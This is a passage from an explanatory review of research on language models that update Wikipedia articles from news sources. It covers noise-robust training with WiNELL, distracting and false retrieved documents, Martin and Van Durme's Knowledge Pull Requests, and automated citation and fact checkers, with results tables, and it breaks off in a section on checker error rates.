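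Repairing records would preserve more of this variety. In the Mankofsky example, deleting "at his home in Los Angeles" would leave a useful update about his death. At the pace of FRUIT's annotators, correcting all 114,000 articles in the training data by hand would take about 62,000 hours. A model could now make the first round of corrections, but someone would still have to check a sample of them for new errors like the one about Joshua King.

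## Does training on noisy sources teach a model to leave the noise out?

Noise-robust training changes the sources paired with the edits a model learns from, whereas filtering changes the selection of edits. Developers add commentary, irrelevant pages or false statements to a source but keep the clean revision as the target, so the model has to learn which parts of its input to ignore.

### The training objective

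Let x be the old paragraph, s the useful facts in the source, n the noise mixed in with them, and y the revision a human editor wrote. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to lower the average of

L = −ln p(y | x, s + n),

which is small when the model gives the human revision a high probability despite the noise.

According to the source in the museum example, Anna Reyes will leave in June 2026 "in a long-overdue shake-up". The human revision ends the sentence after "June 2026". Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to the full stop and most of the rest to the shake-up phrase. The full stop then adds −ln 0.6 = 0.51 to the loss. Raising its probability to 95% reduces that to 0.05 and leaves at most 5% for the commentary.

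Clean sources can't teach a model to leave noise out. If every source contained only facts that belonged in the revision, the model could reach a low loss by copying everything, and it would then copy everything from an opinionated news story too.

The formula defines noise only as whatever the human editor left out, and it treats whatever the editor put in as correct. The second assumption is questionable, because *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2026) found that the accessible sources did not support about 30% of the claims that annotators checked in the main text of biographical articles.

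A stricter method shows the model several noisy versions of one example. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training data for following instructions, in which each example comes with one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data. The target output is identical every time. For an editor model, the loss over K versions would be

L = −(1/K) × [ln p(y | x, s + n₁) + … + ln p(y | x, s + n_K)].

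A model can do well on all K versions only if the noise doesn't affect what it writes. The best-known test on encyclopedia edits used one noisy source per edit.

### How WiNELL finds and writes an update

That test is part of WiNELL, which Gangi Reddy and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Amazon released in July 2025 and published at the ACM Web Conference in 2026. They wanted to shorten the time it takes for news to reach Wikipedia. For a selection of public figures, they compared the dates of edits made in 2024 with the dates of the sources those edits cited, and found that many edits cited sources that were months or years old.

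WiNELL works on one article at a time, in four steps.

1. **Section criteria.** A model reads the whole article and writes down what kind of fact belongs in each section. A section on early life takes biographical background, for example, and one on a career takes its milestones.
2. **Repeated search.** One component searches the web and picks a page. Another extracts possible updates from the page and assigns each to a section.
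3. **Aggregation.** A third component compares each update with the section's text and with the updates already collected. It then ignores the update, adds it or uses it to replace existing content. After a trivial or duplicate update, the search moves on to another aspect of the subject.
4. **Editing.** The fine-tuned editor model rewrites a paragraph to include the update, and a person reviews the result.

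OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the section criteria, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini handled the search and aggregation. The editor was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model by current standards. It can't change tables or infoboxes (the fact boxes beside many articles), where outdated facts are especially visible.

In the complete system, the editor receives an extracted update rather than the whole web page. Extraction removes much of the noise before the editor starts to write, so it is hard to attribute the quality of the final edits to noise-robust training.

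### Less commentary in the edits

Gangi Reddy and colleagues tested the editor models separately on noisier input. After filtering, they had fewer than 2,000 edit records for training and testing combined. The test used more than 600 of these, each about a different subject, which probably left no more than about 1,400 for training.

GPT-4o wrote the sources. For each edit, if the original page was available, it picked out the part that had probably prompted the change. It then expanded this into a paragraph of three or four sentences that combined the facts in the edit with invented commentary.

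GPT-4o also labelled the test material. Key facts were objective facts found in both the source and the human revision but not in the old paragraph. Commentary was subjective material in the source that appeared in neither version of the paragraph. A model then checked whether each item appeared in an edit and counted synonyms as matches.

| Editor | Key facts included | Commentary included | Words changed |
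|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 95.1% | 86.0% | 110.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 80.0% | 32.5% | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 53.1% | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 46.0% | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 90.7% | 20.1% | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 91.7% | 18.7% | 49.8 |
| Human editors | 100% | 0% | 62.9 |

Untuned Qwen copied nearly everything. Fine-tuning cut the commentary it copied by about three quarters, but also lowered its score on key facts by 4.4 percentage points. Llama improved on both measures after fine-tuning. According to the paper's text, the tuned models beat GPT-4o on every main measure, but in its table the tuned Qwen is slightly behind on key facts.

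The task instructions already told models to include only objective information and leave out opinions, but GPT-4o still carried over more than half of the commentary. For models of that generation, fine-tuning on at most about 1,400 examples was evidently more effective at keeping commentary out than instructions alone.

### What else could explain the improvement

The comparison is between tuned and untuned models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. Gangi Reddy and colleagues didn't train a third model on the same edits with the commentary removed from the sources. Such a model might also have learned to write short, dry insertions because Wikipedia's editors do. Both tuned models changed fewer words than the humans did, and an edit with fewer new words has less room for opinion.

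The tuned models also had an advantage because GPT-4o wrote the commentary for both training and testing. They may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style of colourful news writing. Real reporters often put a judgment inside a factual sentence, where it's harder to remove than a separate sentence of praise.

Some evidence suggests that training on noisy sources transfers poorly. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) reports on models that answer questions from retrieved documents. During training, randomly chosen documents replaced the least relevant ones. The models then handled the same kind of noise better in testing, but not necessarily other kinds of noise or new subjects. When the quality of the retrieved documents changed in other ways, the original Llama 3.2 1B was generally more robust than its fine-tuned versions.

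Commentary is also only one kind of noise. GPT-4o wasn't instructed to include irrelevant facts, outdated figures or false statements, so the results don't measure how well the editors would leave them out.

The human editors scored 100% on key facts and 0% on commentary by definition, because a key fact had to appear in the human revision and commentary had to be absent from it. These scores therefore don't measure the editors' skill. Under the same definitions, a model loses marks if it includes a properly attributed opinion that the human editor left out, even where the opinion belongs in the article.

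Neither content score counts invented claims. Suppose the key fact is that Reyes leaves in June and the commentary is "long-overdue". The sentence "Reyes was dismissed in June after a dispute with the board" would get the best possible score on both, because it includes the fact and omits the commentary, even though the dismissal and the dispute are invented. A model can therefore have a low commentary score and still make unsupported claims at a high rate.

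The artificial sources may still have helped keep the model from inventing facts. GPT-4o wrote them to match the edits, so the human revisions probably contained fewer facts missing from the sources. Matching the sources to the edits might be the most useful part of the method, but Gangi Reddy and colleagues didn't test it.

All the models in the table date from 2024, and no published study appears to have repeated the commentary test on the leading models of 2026. Newer models may follow the instruction to leave out opinions much better. The closest result comes from Martin and Van Durme, who didn't measure commentary. They adapted WiNELL's approach to a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-27B, without fine-tuning it, and found a claim precision of 0.837 on Wikipedia articles.

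### WiNELL on a year of Wikipedia edits

Gangi Reddy and colleagues also tested the complete system on real news. They chose 45 popular Wikipedia articles that had received more than 1,400 factual edits in 2024 and ran WiNELL on them for one two-week period of that year at a time, using only news articles published in that period. They then measured how much of what human editors had added in the same period also appeared in WiNELL's edits.

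GPT-4o split each human edit h into separate facts. A fact counted as covered if at least one of WiNELL's edits stated or implied it, which gives

score(h) = (number of covered facts in h) / (number of facts in h).

Coverage is the average score over all the human edits. Soft coverage counts a match anywhere in the article, while hard coverage counts it only if WiNELL put the fact in the same section as the human editor. In an edit about Lewis Hamilton's move to the Ferrari racing team, WiNELL covered three of the four facts in the right section and scored 0.75. A third measure, section accuracy, compares only where the edits went.

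| Version | Hard coverage | Soft coverage | Section accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiNELL | 15.4% | 34.4% | 33.2% |
| Without section criteria | 15.2% | 33.0% | 28.6% |
| With a single search | 9.5% | 21.5% | 19.6% |
| With the human editors' sources | 30.6% | 62.2% | 41.4% |

These figures come from the paper's results table, but the paper's text gives 33.2% for WiNELL's soft coverage and 43.7% for section accuracy with the human editors' sources.

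Repeated search contributed far more than the section criteria did. Finding sources was still the largest obstacle, since soft coverage nearly doubled when WiNELL received the pages that human editors had cited. Part of this gap probably comes from the test design, because human editors often cited old pages and WiNELL could search only the latest two weeks of news.

Even with the right pages, WiNELL missed 38% of the facts. It also put more than half of the facts it did find in a different section from the one human editors chose. Some of WiNELL's choices may have been reasonable, because an appointment could go under either "Career" or "Politics".

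Results were worse for politicians and celebrities than for athletes and organisations. Gangi Reddy and colleagues suggest that the amount of news about famous people makes it harder to tell which developments matter. A match result or an official announcement is easier to recognise as an update than another news story about a senator.

Coverage has a limitation similar to that of the editor scores. It measures how many human additions WiNELL reproduced, not whether the rest of WiNELL's text was correct or belonged in the article. Coverage would stay the same if WiNELL added ten unsupported claims to every edit, or if it added useful facts that the human editors had missed.

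### What five Wikipedia editors thought of the edits

Gangi Reddy and colleagues recruited five volunteers at Wikipedia meetups in the United States and asked them to judge 100 of WiNELL's suggested edits. Each volunteer had made more than 1,000 edits. They would have accepted 68% of the suggestions as they were, accepted 29% after revision, and rejected 3%.

The most common fault was unclear or unsuitable style, at 17%. Subjective content and insignificant changes accounted for 6.5% each, and most rejections were for insignificant or irrelevant material. These results are encouraging for a small editor model working from real news, but they also suggest that some commentary still gets through several steps that should remove it.

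With only 100 edits, the true rate of outright acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 77%, assuming the edits were independent. The volunteers judged no edits by humans or by an untuned model, so we can't tell from their verdicts what the training added.

It's also unclear how closely the reviewers checked the facts. The interface showed them the section before and after the edit, and they could open the cited article if they needed it. A reviewer can spot awkward style or a trivial detail without opening the source, but might miss an invented reason for someone's departure. The 68% is better evidence that the edits looked acceptable to experienced editors than that the sources supported the edits.

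### Training against irrelevant passages

Research on irrelevant material is more advanced in question answering, where a model receives a question and a set of passages found by a search. Some of these passages are distractors, which look relevant but don't contain the answer. *MUDDLE* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the harm from an irrelevant passage depends on how it relates to the question, and that some off-topic documents help. Training a model on sources with random text added may therefore prepare it poorly to ignore a news story about nearly the same subject.

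Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, developed a way to find the most harmful distractors. They gave a model a question q and an irrelevant passage p, with instructions to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A score near 0 means the model identifies the passage as useless, and a score near 1 means it almost always answers anyway. Scores correlated strongly across models, so a passage that misled one model tended to mislead the others.

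The researchers collected distractors in two ways. They searched for passages that ranked highly but didn't contain the answer, and they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages of four types:

- a passage on a closely related topic
- a passage describing a hypothetical situation with a different answer
- a passage that mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it
- a passage that presents a wrong answer as uncertain, with words such as "may have been".

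Of the four, passages with uncertain statements distracted models most on average, and those on related topics distracted them least. In one example, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". A correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor said that many people wrongly believed the song had first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, read both and answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

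An editor model that read this way would be dangerous, because if a newspaper reported that the museum denied dismissing Anna Reyes, the model might write that the museum dismissed her. Larger models may be safer. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage had a distracting effect of only 0.04 on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 1.00 on Falcon-3-3B.

Distractors still reduced the accuracy of large models, however. Adding a strong distractor to a correct passage lowered the accuracy of seven models by 6 to 11 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. Weak distractors lowered Llama's accuracy by only one point.

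Better search can make the retrieved passages more distracting to a language model. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down, and that a second ranking step increased the effect. Irrelevant passages that a search engine ranks highly are apparently also more likely to mislead a language model. *Rethinking the Hidden Risk of Reranking* (ACM *WWW '26*, 2026) similarly reports that re-ranking moved both correct and harmful documents towards the top.

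### Training on the hardest distractors

Amiraz and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. In half of the "hard" training examples, one passage contained the answer and four were strong distractors, while in the rest all five were distractors. For comparison, they trained other versions on ordinary search results. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on new questions from the same collection, Natural Questions.

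| Training passages | Accuracy when a passage had the answer | Accuracy when none did |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% | 12.8% |
| Top search results | 62.4% | 21.0% |
| Re-ranked search results | 63.2% | 19.9% |
| Hardest distractors | 59.8% | 32.0% |

The version trained on the hardest distractors had the best overall accuracy, 49.4%, compared with 47.0% for the next best version. Almost all of its advantage came from questions that no passage answered. When a passage did contain the answer, it was slightly less accurate than the versions trained on ordinary search results.

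When no passage contained the answer, the model could be right only by remembering it, so the training had taught it to ignore unhelpful documents and rely on memory. This is useful for a general assistant, but an encyclopedia needs claims that come from its sources. If an editor model ignores an irrelevant page and supplies the fact from memory, the claim is unsupported, and it is also out of date if the fact has changed since the model was trained.

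Other recent methods also choose their training noise deliberately. Conflict-Aware RAG, also presented at *WWW '26*, compares the probabilities a model gives its answers when it uses different sources of knowledge. It uses the differences to choose distracting documents for fine-tuning, then to build pairs of better and worse answers for preference training. Its developers report significant gains on six question sets. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) introduces NoisyInstruct, a training set whose noise ranges from random documents and chat messages to passages written to resemble useful ones.

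### Learning to make no edit

For an editor model, the equivalent of "NO-RESPONSE" is to return the old paragraph unchanged. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that their measure could apply to any task that requires separating relevant information from distractions. A version for editing might be

DE(x, p) = 1 − P(x | x, p),

where x is the old paragraph and p is a page with nothing to add to it. Developers could use this score to find the pages most likely to cause a needless edit, and then train on those pages with the unchanged paragraph as the target.

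Gangi Reddy and colleagues removed edits that didn't change the content from the training data for WiNELL's editor, so every example paired a source with a real change. A model trained only on such examples learns that a source always calls for an edit. WiNELL's aggregation step compensates by discarding unsuitable updates before they reach the editor, which would be riskier to use without that step.

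The proportion of these examples also matters. If half of the training records ended in no change, the model might start to ignore real news, just as a general warning about outdated facts made GPT-4 decline questions it could have answered. A developer would need to measure both needless edits and missed updates, and neither WiNELL's commentary score nor its coverage score fully measures both.

### False documents

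The distractors in these experiments were mostly irrelevant or contained hedges such as "may have been". In an October study, *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on documents that state falsehoods plainly. They used 144 questions about facts that change quickly, such as records and recent events, and gave each model pages containing the correct answer along with several kinds of distractors.

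Some distractors were real pages that were either out of date or about a slightly different question, such as a record for the United States instead of the world. The researchers made false ones by putting new dates on outdated pages without changing their content, as a site might do to attract readers. They also had a language model rewrite correct pages, replacing a name or other detail and changing as little else as possible. In an example about Album of the Year awards, an outdated page has Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea tied at four wins each, while a false one gives John Hanes the record with six.

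| Pages supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Only pages with the correct answer | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Also outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Also outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| The same mix with false pages | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same pages, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone reduced accuracy modestly. When the mix also included false pages, GPT-5.4-mini gave over a quarter fewer correct answers than with outdated pages alone. The amount of text doesn't explain this drop, because Hu and colleagues kept the number of distractors roughly the same. In a separate test, increasing the number of outdated pages from 5 to 20 made no significant difference.

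The models relied heavily on labels such as web addresses and dates. The false pages had suspicious invented addresses, such as totally-real-news.info, and hiding all the addresses lowered both models' scores by another eight or nine points. When Hu and colleagues swapped the web domains of false and correct pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Swapping the dates of outdated and current pages lowered it by 7.3 points.

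Dates and domains are reasonable clues, and human editors use them too, but they fail when a respectable newspaper makes a mistake or an old story gets a new date. An editor model that has learned to favor certain sites will state their errors as fact.

Asking a model to judge each document before answering improved accuracy on the mix with false pages. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 43.1% to 57.6%, and from 34.0% to 43.1% when the addresses were hidden. Qwen3.8-27B improved by similar amounts. The models could evidently recognise some bad evidence when told to look for it, but didn't do so reliably on their own. However, the extra step slightly lowered both models' accuracy when the mix contained only real pages.

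Hu and colleagues didn't train any models to resist false documents or run this test on larger models such as GPT-5.4, which would have cost nearly $900 per model. Two people checked 30 of the questions and could always identify the right answer, but adding the false pages may have made other questions ambiguous. The invented domains also make the test partly artificial.

The noise in *Lost in the Noise* was much easier to resist. Hu and colleagues note that it lowered accuracy by only about 1% on SealQA, a set of difficult search questions from which they took 64 of their 144 questions. A model that performs well on one noisy test can therefore fail badly on another.

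### Real web pages and larger models

Hu and colleagues also tested larger models on the live web, without planted distractors. On the same 144 questions, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 49.3%. These models date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

The researchers then looked for the causes of the two best models' failures. They checked whether the search had found the necessary information, and reran each question with only the pages that contained it. If the model succeeded with those pages alone but failed with the other search results included, they counted the failure as distraction. If it failed even with those pages alone, they attributed the failure to how it read the evidence.

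Problems in using the evidence appeared in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's reviewed failures, and problems in finding it appeared in 27.8%. Some failures involved both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction caused most of the problems in using the evidence. Noise from ordinary web pages was therefore still a serious problem for strong models in 2026, at least on questions chosen for their difficulty.

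WiNELL's results point to a different bottleneck, since it improved most when it was given the right pages. The two findings are compatible because WiNELL used a smaller model for searching and had to find what had changed, whereas the models in the later study had a specific question to answer.

### Why false statements are harder to resist than opinions

A model can learn to recognize commentary such as "long-overdue" from its wording and leave it out, but a false date looks like a correct one. If a blog says that Reyes will leave in July but the museum has announced June, nothing in the blog's sentence shows that the month is wrong.

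Suppose 5% of the sources in a training set contain a false detail that can't be identified as false from the text. None of the three possible targets for those records teaches the model to detect the falsehood.

- If the human editor believed the source, the revision repeats the false detail and training rewards copying it.
- If the editor knew the right detail from elsewhere, the revision contains a fact that the source lacks, so training rewards writing from memory.
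- If the editor left the article alone, training rewards making no change, but the model can't tell which sources call for this.

In the third case, the best the model can do is give "no change" a probability of 5% for every source of this kind. If it writes whatever is most likely, it will copy the detail every time and be wrong in 5% of edits. More training examples wouldn't help, because the source doesn't contain the necessary information.

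The model needs something to compare the source with, such as a second source, a record of the site's reliability, or the old article. If the article says that the museum closes permanently on June 30, a source's claim about a departure in July is worth checking. Noise-robust training could teach a model to use such evidence if the training records include it. WiNELL's editors learned from one source at a time, so they had only the old paragraph for comparison.

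A model can also check a source's claims against what it learned in training, but accurate news can contradict that knowledge too. Training the model to discount surprising claims could therefore make it more likely to reject both false claims and true updates.

Most of the evidence on irrelevant and false passages also comes from question answering, which differs from editing in ways that affect the results. A question tells the model what to look for and usually has one short answer. An editor model has to decide for itself which of a source's many facts are worth including, and it has an old paragraph to preserve.

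The scoring also differs, because Amiraz and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right words anywhere. An answer that gave the right film could pass even if it added something false from a distractor, which would be an error in an encyclopedia. An editor model could therefore score perfectly by this standard and still leave the noise in the article.

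## Can an edit be checked claim by claim before it is published?

Training doesn't remove every error from an editor model's output, so a careful system would also check each edit before publishing it. It can sort the claims in a source before the model writes, or compare the finished draft with the source.

### Knowledge Pull Requests

Programmers working on shared code usually propose changes through pull requests, which colleagues inspect and then merge or reject. In September 2026, Martin and Van Durme adapted this idea to documents and called the result a Knowledge Pull Request. In their experiments, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, carried out all the automatic steps.

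1. **Split the texts into claims.** The model does this for both the source and the article.
2. **Label each source claim.** A claim is covered if the article already states or implies it, conflicting if the article gives an incompatible date, number or name, and absent otherwise. For covered and conflicting claims, the model copies out the passage in the article that it relied on.
3. **Drop the irrelevant claims.** Covered claims drop out too.
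4. **Route the rest.** Each remaining claim goes to the section it fits best, or to a new section if it fits none.
5. **Rewrite only those sections.** The model merges related facts into fluent sentences, with instructions to keep existing information and invent nothing. Other sections stay exactly as they were.
6. **Show the reviewer the result.** The reviewer gets a list of claims, including the conflicts, and a separate record of the changes to the text.

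Wikipedia's edit history shows which words changed, but not which facts. A reviewer with a list of claims can reject a claim before reading the prose around it, or restore one that the system dropped.

In an invented example, an article says that Anna Reyes has directed the Port Museum since 2019. A newspaper then reports that Lena Ortiz took over on July 1, 2026.

| Claim in the newspaper | Likely label | What happens to it |
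|---|---|---|
| The museum is by the harbour | Covered | The system drops it |
| Ortiz used to run a gallery | Absent | It goes to the section on staff |
| The café has raised its prices | Absent, but irrelevant | The system drops it |
| Ortiz is the director | Conflicting | It goes to the reviewer |

A reviewer could approve the change of director in seconds. But Martin and Van Durme's experiments had no reviewer, and their system withheld every conflicting claim. It would therefore add Ortiz's gallery to the article but still name Reyes as director. They withheld these claims because resolving a conflict requires deciding which source to believe, which they consider an open problem. However, the conflicting claim is often the new information that an update is meant to add.

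### The test on Wikipedia articles

Martin and Van Durme first tested the method on revision rather than updating. They used 599 English Wikipedia articles, with versions of the same articles in 49 other languages as sources. They compared the method with two simpler ones. One, adapted from WiNELL, rewrote each section from the raw text of the sources. The other split the sources into claims but did not filter them before rewriting.

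| Method | Precision of added text | New information included | Original information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 0.837 | 0.716 | 0.946 |
| Unfiltered claims | 0.853 | 0.786 | 0.943 |
| Knowledge Pull Request | 0.878 | 0.891 | 0.950 |

A claim precision of 0.878 means that the sources did not support about 12 of every 100 claims in the added sentences. The other 88 could still include errors copied from the sources. Rewriting from raw text left about 16 unsupported, and using unfiltered claims left about 15. Filtering therefore reduced unsupported claims somewhat more than splitting the text into claims did, and it also brought the larger gain in new information.

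A method with a lower error rate can still leave more errors in each article if it adds more text. Knowledge Pull Requests added an average of 1,299 words, compared with 898 for unfiltered claims. If both methods added the same number of claims per word, Knowledge Pull Requests would leave about 20% more unsupported claims in each article.

Some of the errors probably arose in the first step, when a model extracted the claims. Martin and Van Durme checked extracted claims against their source sentences. For languages other than English, the sentences supported 89.0% of the claims, while 9.2% of the claims contained information that was not in the sentence. The figures for English were nearly the same, so translation was not the main cause. Some of these errors may be harmless, because the extracting model was given the whole paragraph and could take a name or date from a neighbouring sentence,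 while the checking model was given only one sentence.

The sources in this test were also much cleaner than a blog post. Other Wikipedia editions are already written as encyclopedias, so the researchers turned off the relevance filter. The method has no separate step for removing opinions, and an example in its extraction instructions lists "Hurricane Irma was extremely powerful" as a claim. A blogger's "long-overdue" could become a claim in the same way, and the system could then label it absent from the article and add it.

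Seven models also answered questions using the original and revised articles. On facts that had appeared only in other languages, their average accuracy rose from 29.5% with the original English articles to 69.2% after Knowledge Pull Requests. Accuracy was 48.4% after rewriting from raw text and 58.5% after using unfiltered claims. On facts already in the English articles, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.7% with Knowledge Pull Requests, and the simpler methods caused a similar loss. The revised articles were 2.3 times as long as the originals, which may have made the old facts harder to find.

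### Later and conflicting sources

Updating a report from independent documents was harder than combining Wikipedia editions. Martin and Van Durme used RAGTIME, a collection of report requests with relevant documents in several languages. A model wrote a first report from some of the documents, and each method then updated it with the rest. They split the documents in three ways: by date, by putting conflicting or complementary facts on different sides, and by giving each side about the same number of facts.

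| How the documents were divided | Method | Precision | Earlier facts included | New facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By date | Raw text | 0.620 | 0.649 | 0.632 |
| By date | Knowledge Pull Request | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.682 |
| By conflict | Raw text | 0.666 | 0.625 | 0.429 |
| By conflict | Knowledge Pull Request | 0.811 | 0.782 | 0.571 |
| Evenly | Raw text | 0.692 | 0.739 | 0.537 |
| Evenly | Knowledge Pull Request | 0.841 | 0.856 | 0.632 |

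Knowledge Pull Requests did better on every measure, but when later documents arrived, 27% of the claims in the updated reports still lacked support. Writing a new report from scratch was more precise in all three tests but included at most a third of the new facts.

The conflict test is weaker evidence than its name suggests. In one conflict, documents gave a margin of victory as 2.7% and 3%, which may be the same figure rounded. The second set of documents added an average of only 0.5 new facts per report, so the difference between 0.571 and 0.429 is based on very few facts. A claim counted as supported if any document from either set supported it, so a method could replace a correct figure with a wrong one from a later document without losing precision.

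### How much a reviewer has to check

Martin and Van Durme estimated how much work review would take by counting the separate blocks of new or replaced text that a reviewer would have to approve.

| Test | Method | Blocks to approve | Words added | Original text left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Raw text | 14.7 | 1,374 | 96.9% |
| Wikipedia | Unfiltered claims | 25.3 | 898 | 94.6% |
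| Wikipedia | Knowledge Pull Request | 11.2 | 1,299 | 97.3% |
| RAGTIME | New report from scratch | 56.1 | 770 | 37.3% |
| RAGTIME | Raw text | 12.5 | 3,091 | 98.2% |
| RAGTIME | Knowledge Pull Request | 20.5 | 3,475 | 96.3% |

Knowledge Pull Requests produced the fewest blocks on Wikipedia, but on RAGTIME they produced more than rewriting from raw text did.

The count treats a changed word and a new paragraph as equal work. On Wikipedia, the average block from a Knowledge Pull Request was about 116 words long, compared with 35 for unfiltered claims. If a block contains ten claims, each with an independent 87.8% chance of support, the chance that at least one is unsupported is

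1 − 0.878¹⁰ ≈ 73%.

A reviewer who approves whole blocks would therefore often approve an error. The list of claims should help, but no study has yet tested whether the list makes editors faster or more accurate. Martin and Van Durme say such a study is necessary.

### Finding citations that do not support their sentence

A system can also check text after it is written. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, SIDE, which was built mainly at Meta to find weak citations and suggest replacements. SIDE turns a sentence and its context into search queries, then searches 134 million web pages for candidates. A second model scores how well each passage supports the sentence, and a page gets the score of its best passage. If a candidate scores higher than the existing citation, SIDE recommends it.

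The scoring model was trained to rank the citation that Wikipedia's editors had chosen above the pages the search had found, even though some of the editors' citations were bad.

Petroni and colleagues tested a citation checker on citations that editors had tagged as failing verification and citations from Wikipedia's best articles. At a cautious setting, about 90% of the citations it flagged were bad, but it found only 15% of the bad ones. Counting the parts of a web address also worked surprisingly well, because many failed citations pointed to a site's front page instead of a particular article.

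Crowdworkers preferred SIDE's suggestions to the existing citations 70% of the time for the 10% of citations that SIDE ranked weakest. However, they often disagreed with one another and saw only one passage from each page. The researchers re-examined 136 citations in which the crowdworkers had found no evidence, and found full evidence in 30% of them, either in one passage or spread over several.

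Wikipedia users, who could read the full pages, chose SIDE's suggestion less often, in 26% of 106 judgments, and chose the existing citation in 16%. For the version published in 2023, Scientific American reports that 21% preferred SIDE's suggestion, 10% preferred the existing citation, and 39% had no preference.

Newer checkers use general language models, but they still cannot access many sources. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* describes how a Wikimedia Foundation researcher collected 300 edits from December 2025 that appeared to add citations. Almost half of the citations could not be checked automatically because they had no web address, the site blocked automatic access, or the text was behind a paywall.

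The researcher also read the first 51 sources by hand, all from editors with fewer than ten edits. About 30% fully supported the claim, 25% supported part of it and 25% did not support it. Most of the others were in another language or inaccessible. Partial support was common because the average sentence had 4.5 parts. One sentence described Soundgarden as among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it joined A&M Records in 1989. A source might confirm the record deal but not the date, or confirm both but not that the band was among the first.

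In a small trial on 37 of these claims, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B was good at recognising unsupported ones but sometimes too strict about the rest. For instance, it flagged a description of the singer Sabrina Carpenter as American because her nationality was not in the source. A human editor would probably accept that description, and would be right to in most articles.

Even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when bad citations are rare. Alaexis's *AI Source Verification* describes a volunteer-built tool that detects about 70% of bad citations and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. In Alaexis's testing, roughly 1 in 20 to 50 references had a real problem. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 references, 50 of them bad, and the tool wrongly flags 15% of the good ones. It would give 35 correct warnings and about 142 false ones, so about four in five warnings would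 be wrong. If only 20 of the references were bad, about nine in ten warnings would be wrong.

Checking whether a reference exists has the same problem. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), if 2% of references are fake, only 16.3% of warnings from the best independent checker are correct. Recent references were especially difficult. On a set from 2024 and 2025, most of the models wrongly flagged 89% of the genuine references, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7%. An encyclopedia update usually cites something recent, so a checker that relies on memory could reject the sources the update needs.

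### Correcting a draft against evidence

A checker that finds an unsupported claim can also try to correct it. *PURR* (2023) trained a small model to do this. A large language model added errors to accurate text, and the small model learned to restore the original using relevant evidence. It made text agree with the evidence better than earlier editing methods did, and ran orders of magnitude faster. Training requires no human corrections, but the approach depends on how closely the added errors resemble real ones, so a model that has learned to replace a wrong name may not recognise an invented reason for someone's departure.

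*CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a newer system that searches for its own evidence. It splits a text into claims and looks for information from the time of the claim and from the present, preferring original sources such as official records. It then judges each claim. It labels the whole text false if any claim is false, and unverifiable if no claim is false but at least one can't be verified. Finally, it writes an explanation that identifies the errors, corrects them and links to evidence.

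Another component scores the explanation out of 7 and sends it back for revision if it scores below 4. It gives 2 points for finding every error, 2 for correcting every error, and up to 3 for the links. An explanation could therefore pass with no working links, which would be unacceptable in an encyclopedia.

Splitting a text into claims can also change its meaning. Eldifrawi and colleagues illustrate the step by breaking "Earth is a blue, flat star" into three claims, one of which is "Earth is round". That claim is true but contradicts the original sentence, so a checker would approve it and miss the original error.

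Newer evidence can also mislead a corrector. Eldifrawi and colleagues looked for benchmark claims on which three models agreed with one another but not with the human label, and concluded that the benchmark's evidence was outdated or lacked context. One claim, which the benchmark labelled true, was that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks did not protect the public from the coronavirus. All three models called it false after reading a later account, which explained that officials had reversed their advice and had originally wanted to save masks for health workers.

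The benchmark was right because the Surgeon General wrote on Twitter in February 2020 that masks were not effective for the general public, and later advice doesn't change what he said. An editor model that treats later advice as disproving such a statement could delete accurate history from an article while trying to remove outdated facts.

### How often automatic checkers are wrong

A checker can accept an unsupported claim or reject a supported one. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, measured both errors on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims that people had checked against source documents. Their system, also called GauntletScore, combines three models and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson are founders of the company that sells it.

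Claim checkers are usually scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Guessing gives 50%. GauntletScore reached 79.5% in November 2026, level with the best published checker. On 358 claims from Wikipedia citations it reached 81.9%, below the six leading published systems, which scored 82.7–87.1%.

The table starts with 100 claims, 12 of them unsupported, as in the Wikipedia test of Knowledge Pull Requests, and applies the error rates that Hobbs and Hinson report. The single model is one of GauntletScore's three models, used alone.

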